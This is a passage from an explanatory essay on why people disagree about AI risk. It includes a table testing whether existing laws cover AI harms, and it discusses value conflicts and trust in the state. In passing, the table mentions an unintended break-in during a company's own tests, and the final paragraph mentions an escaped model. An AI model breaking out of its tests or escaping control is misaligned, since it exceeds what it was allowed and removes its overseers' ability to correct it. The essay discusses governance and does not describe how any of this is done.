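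*Why They Disagree (2025)* reached a similar diagnosis by analysing arguments about AI risk from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that the disagreements were mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. That is encouraging because events can prove a prediction wrong, but predictions about 2100 may not be tested in time to help lawmakers.

### Tests for each premise

The claim that existing rules suffice is easier to test than estimates of the chance of extinction, because its four premises are all about what courts, companies and officials do now.

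| Premise | Observation that would support it | Observation that would undermine it | Where the evidence stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application: a rule already in force applies | Courts apply ordinary law to harm from both released products and internal tests | A court rejects a well-proved claim because no rule covers the conduct | Fairly good for released products, though the states' suits against OpenAI are pending; untested for an unintended break-in during a company's own tests |
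| Purpose: the rule achieves its aim | Developers reduce their largest risks because of liability or current safety laws | A company obeys every rule and still runs a serious, avoidable risk | Doubtful: damages cannot exceed what a company can pay, and California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold |
| Enforcement: some body has the authority, information and skill | An audit finds that regulators get complete records quickly and can check them | Regulators learn of violations from journalists, or cannot tell whether companies comply | Weak: a senior California legislator said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, and the state's register of auditors is not due until 2029 |
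| Timing: the rule takes effect early enough | In a realistic exercise, officials lawfully stop a dangerous training run before it causes harm | Officials can act only after a release or an injury | Weak for training; the June 2026 export controls stopped two released models within hours, but on doubtful legal authority |

The evidence against the last two premises is strongest for work inside laboratories, and it should not count against the rules that banks or hospitals follow when they use AI. Some of it may reflect that new laws have not had time to work. If California's attorney general obtained OpenAI's internal records and showed that the company had broken its published safety framework, that would strengthen the case that the existing rules can be enforced, even though the company had behaved badly.

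### Disagreements that evidence cannot settle

Two people can agree that an accident has a 1 percent chance of happening and still disagree about whether to pay to prevent it. One may accept the risk for faster medical research, while the other may refuse to let a company impose it on people who never agreed to it. More data could correct their estimates of the benefits and the danger, but they would still have to decide how to weigh one against the other and how much extra weight to give an irreversible loss.

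People also interpret the same evidence using different starting assumptions. In the forecasting study, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Both patterns have occurred in history, and no experiment can show in advance which one AI will follow.

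People also disagree about how far to trust the state. A power to stop a training run could prevent a disaster, but a president could also use it to punish a company that had criticised him. People who fear this abuse more than an escaped model may oppose the power even if they accept every finding about the danger. Others may want officials to have it, even if they sometimes misuse it, because they expect companies to hide their failures. A published standard and a quick appeal to a judge would ease some of the opponents' fears, but only if they trusted the judges.
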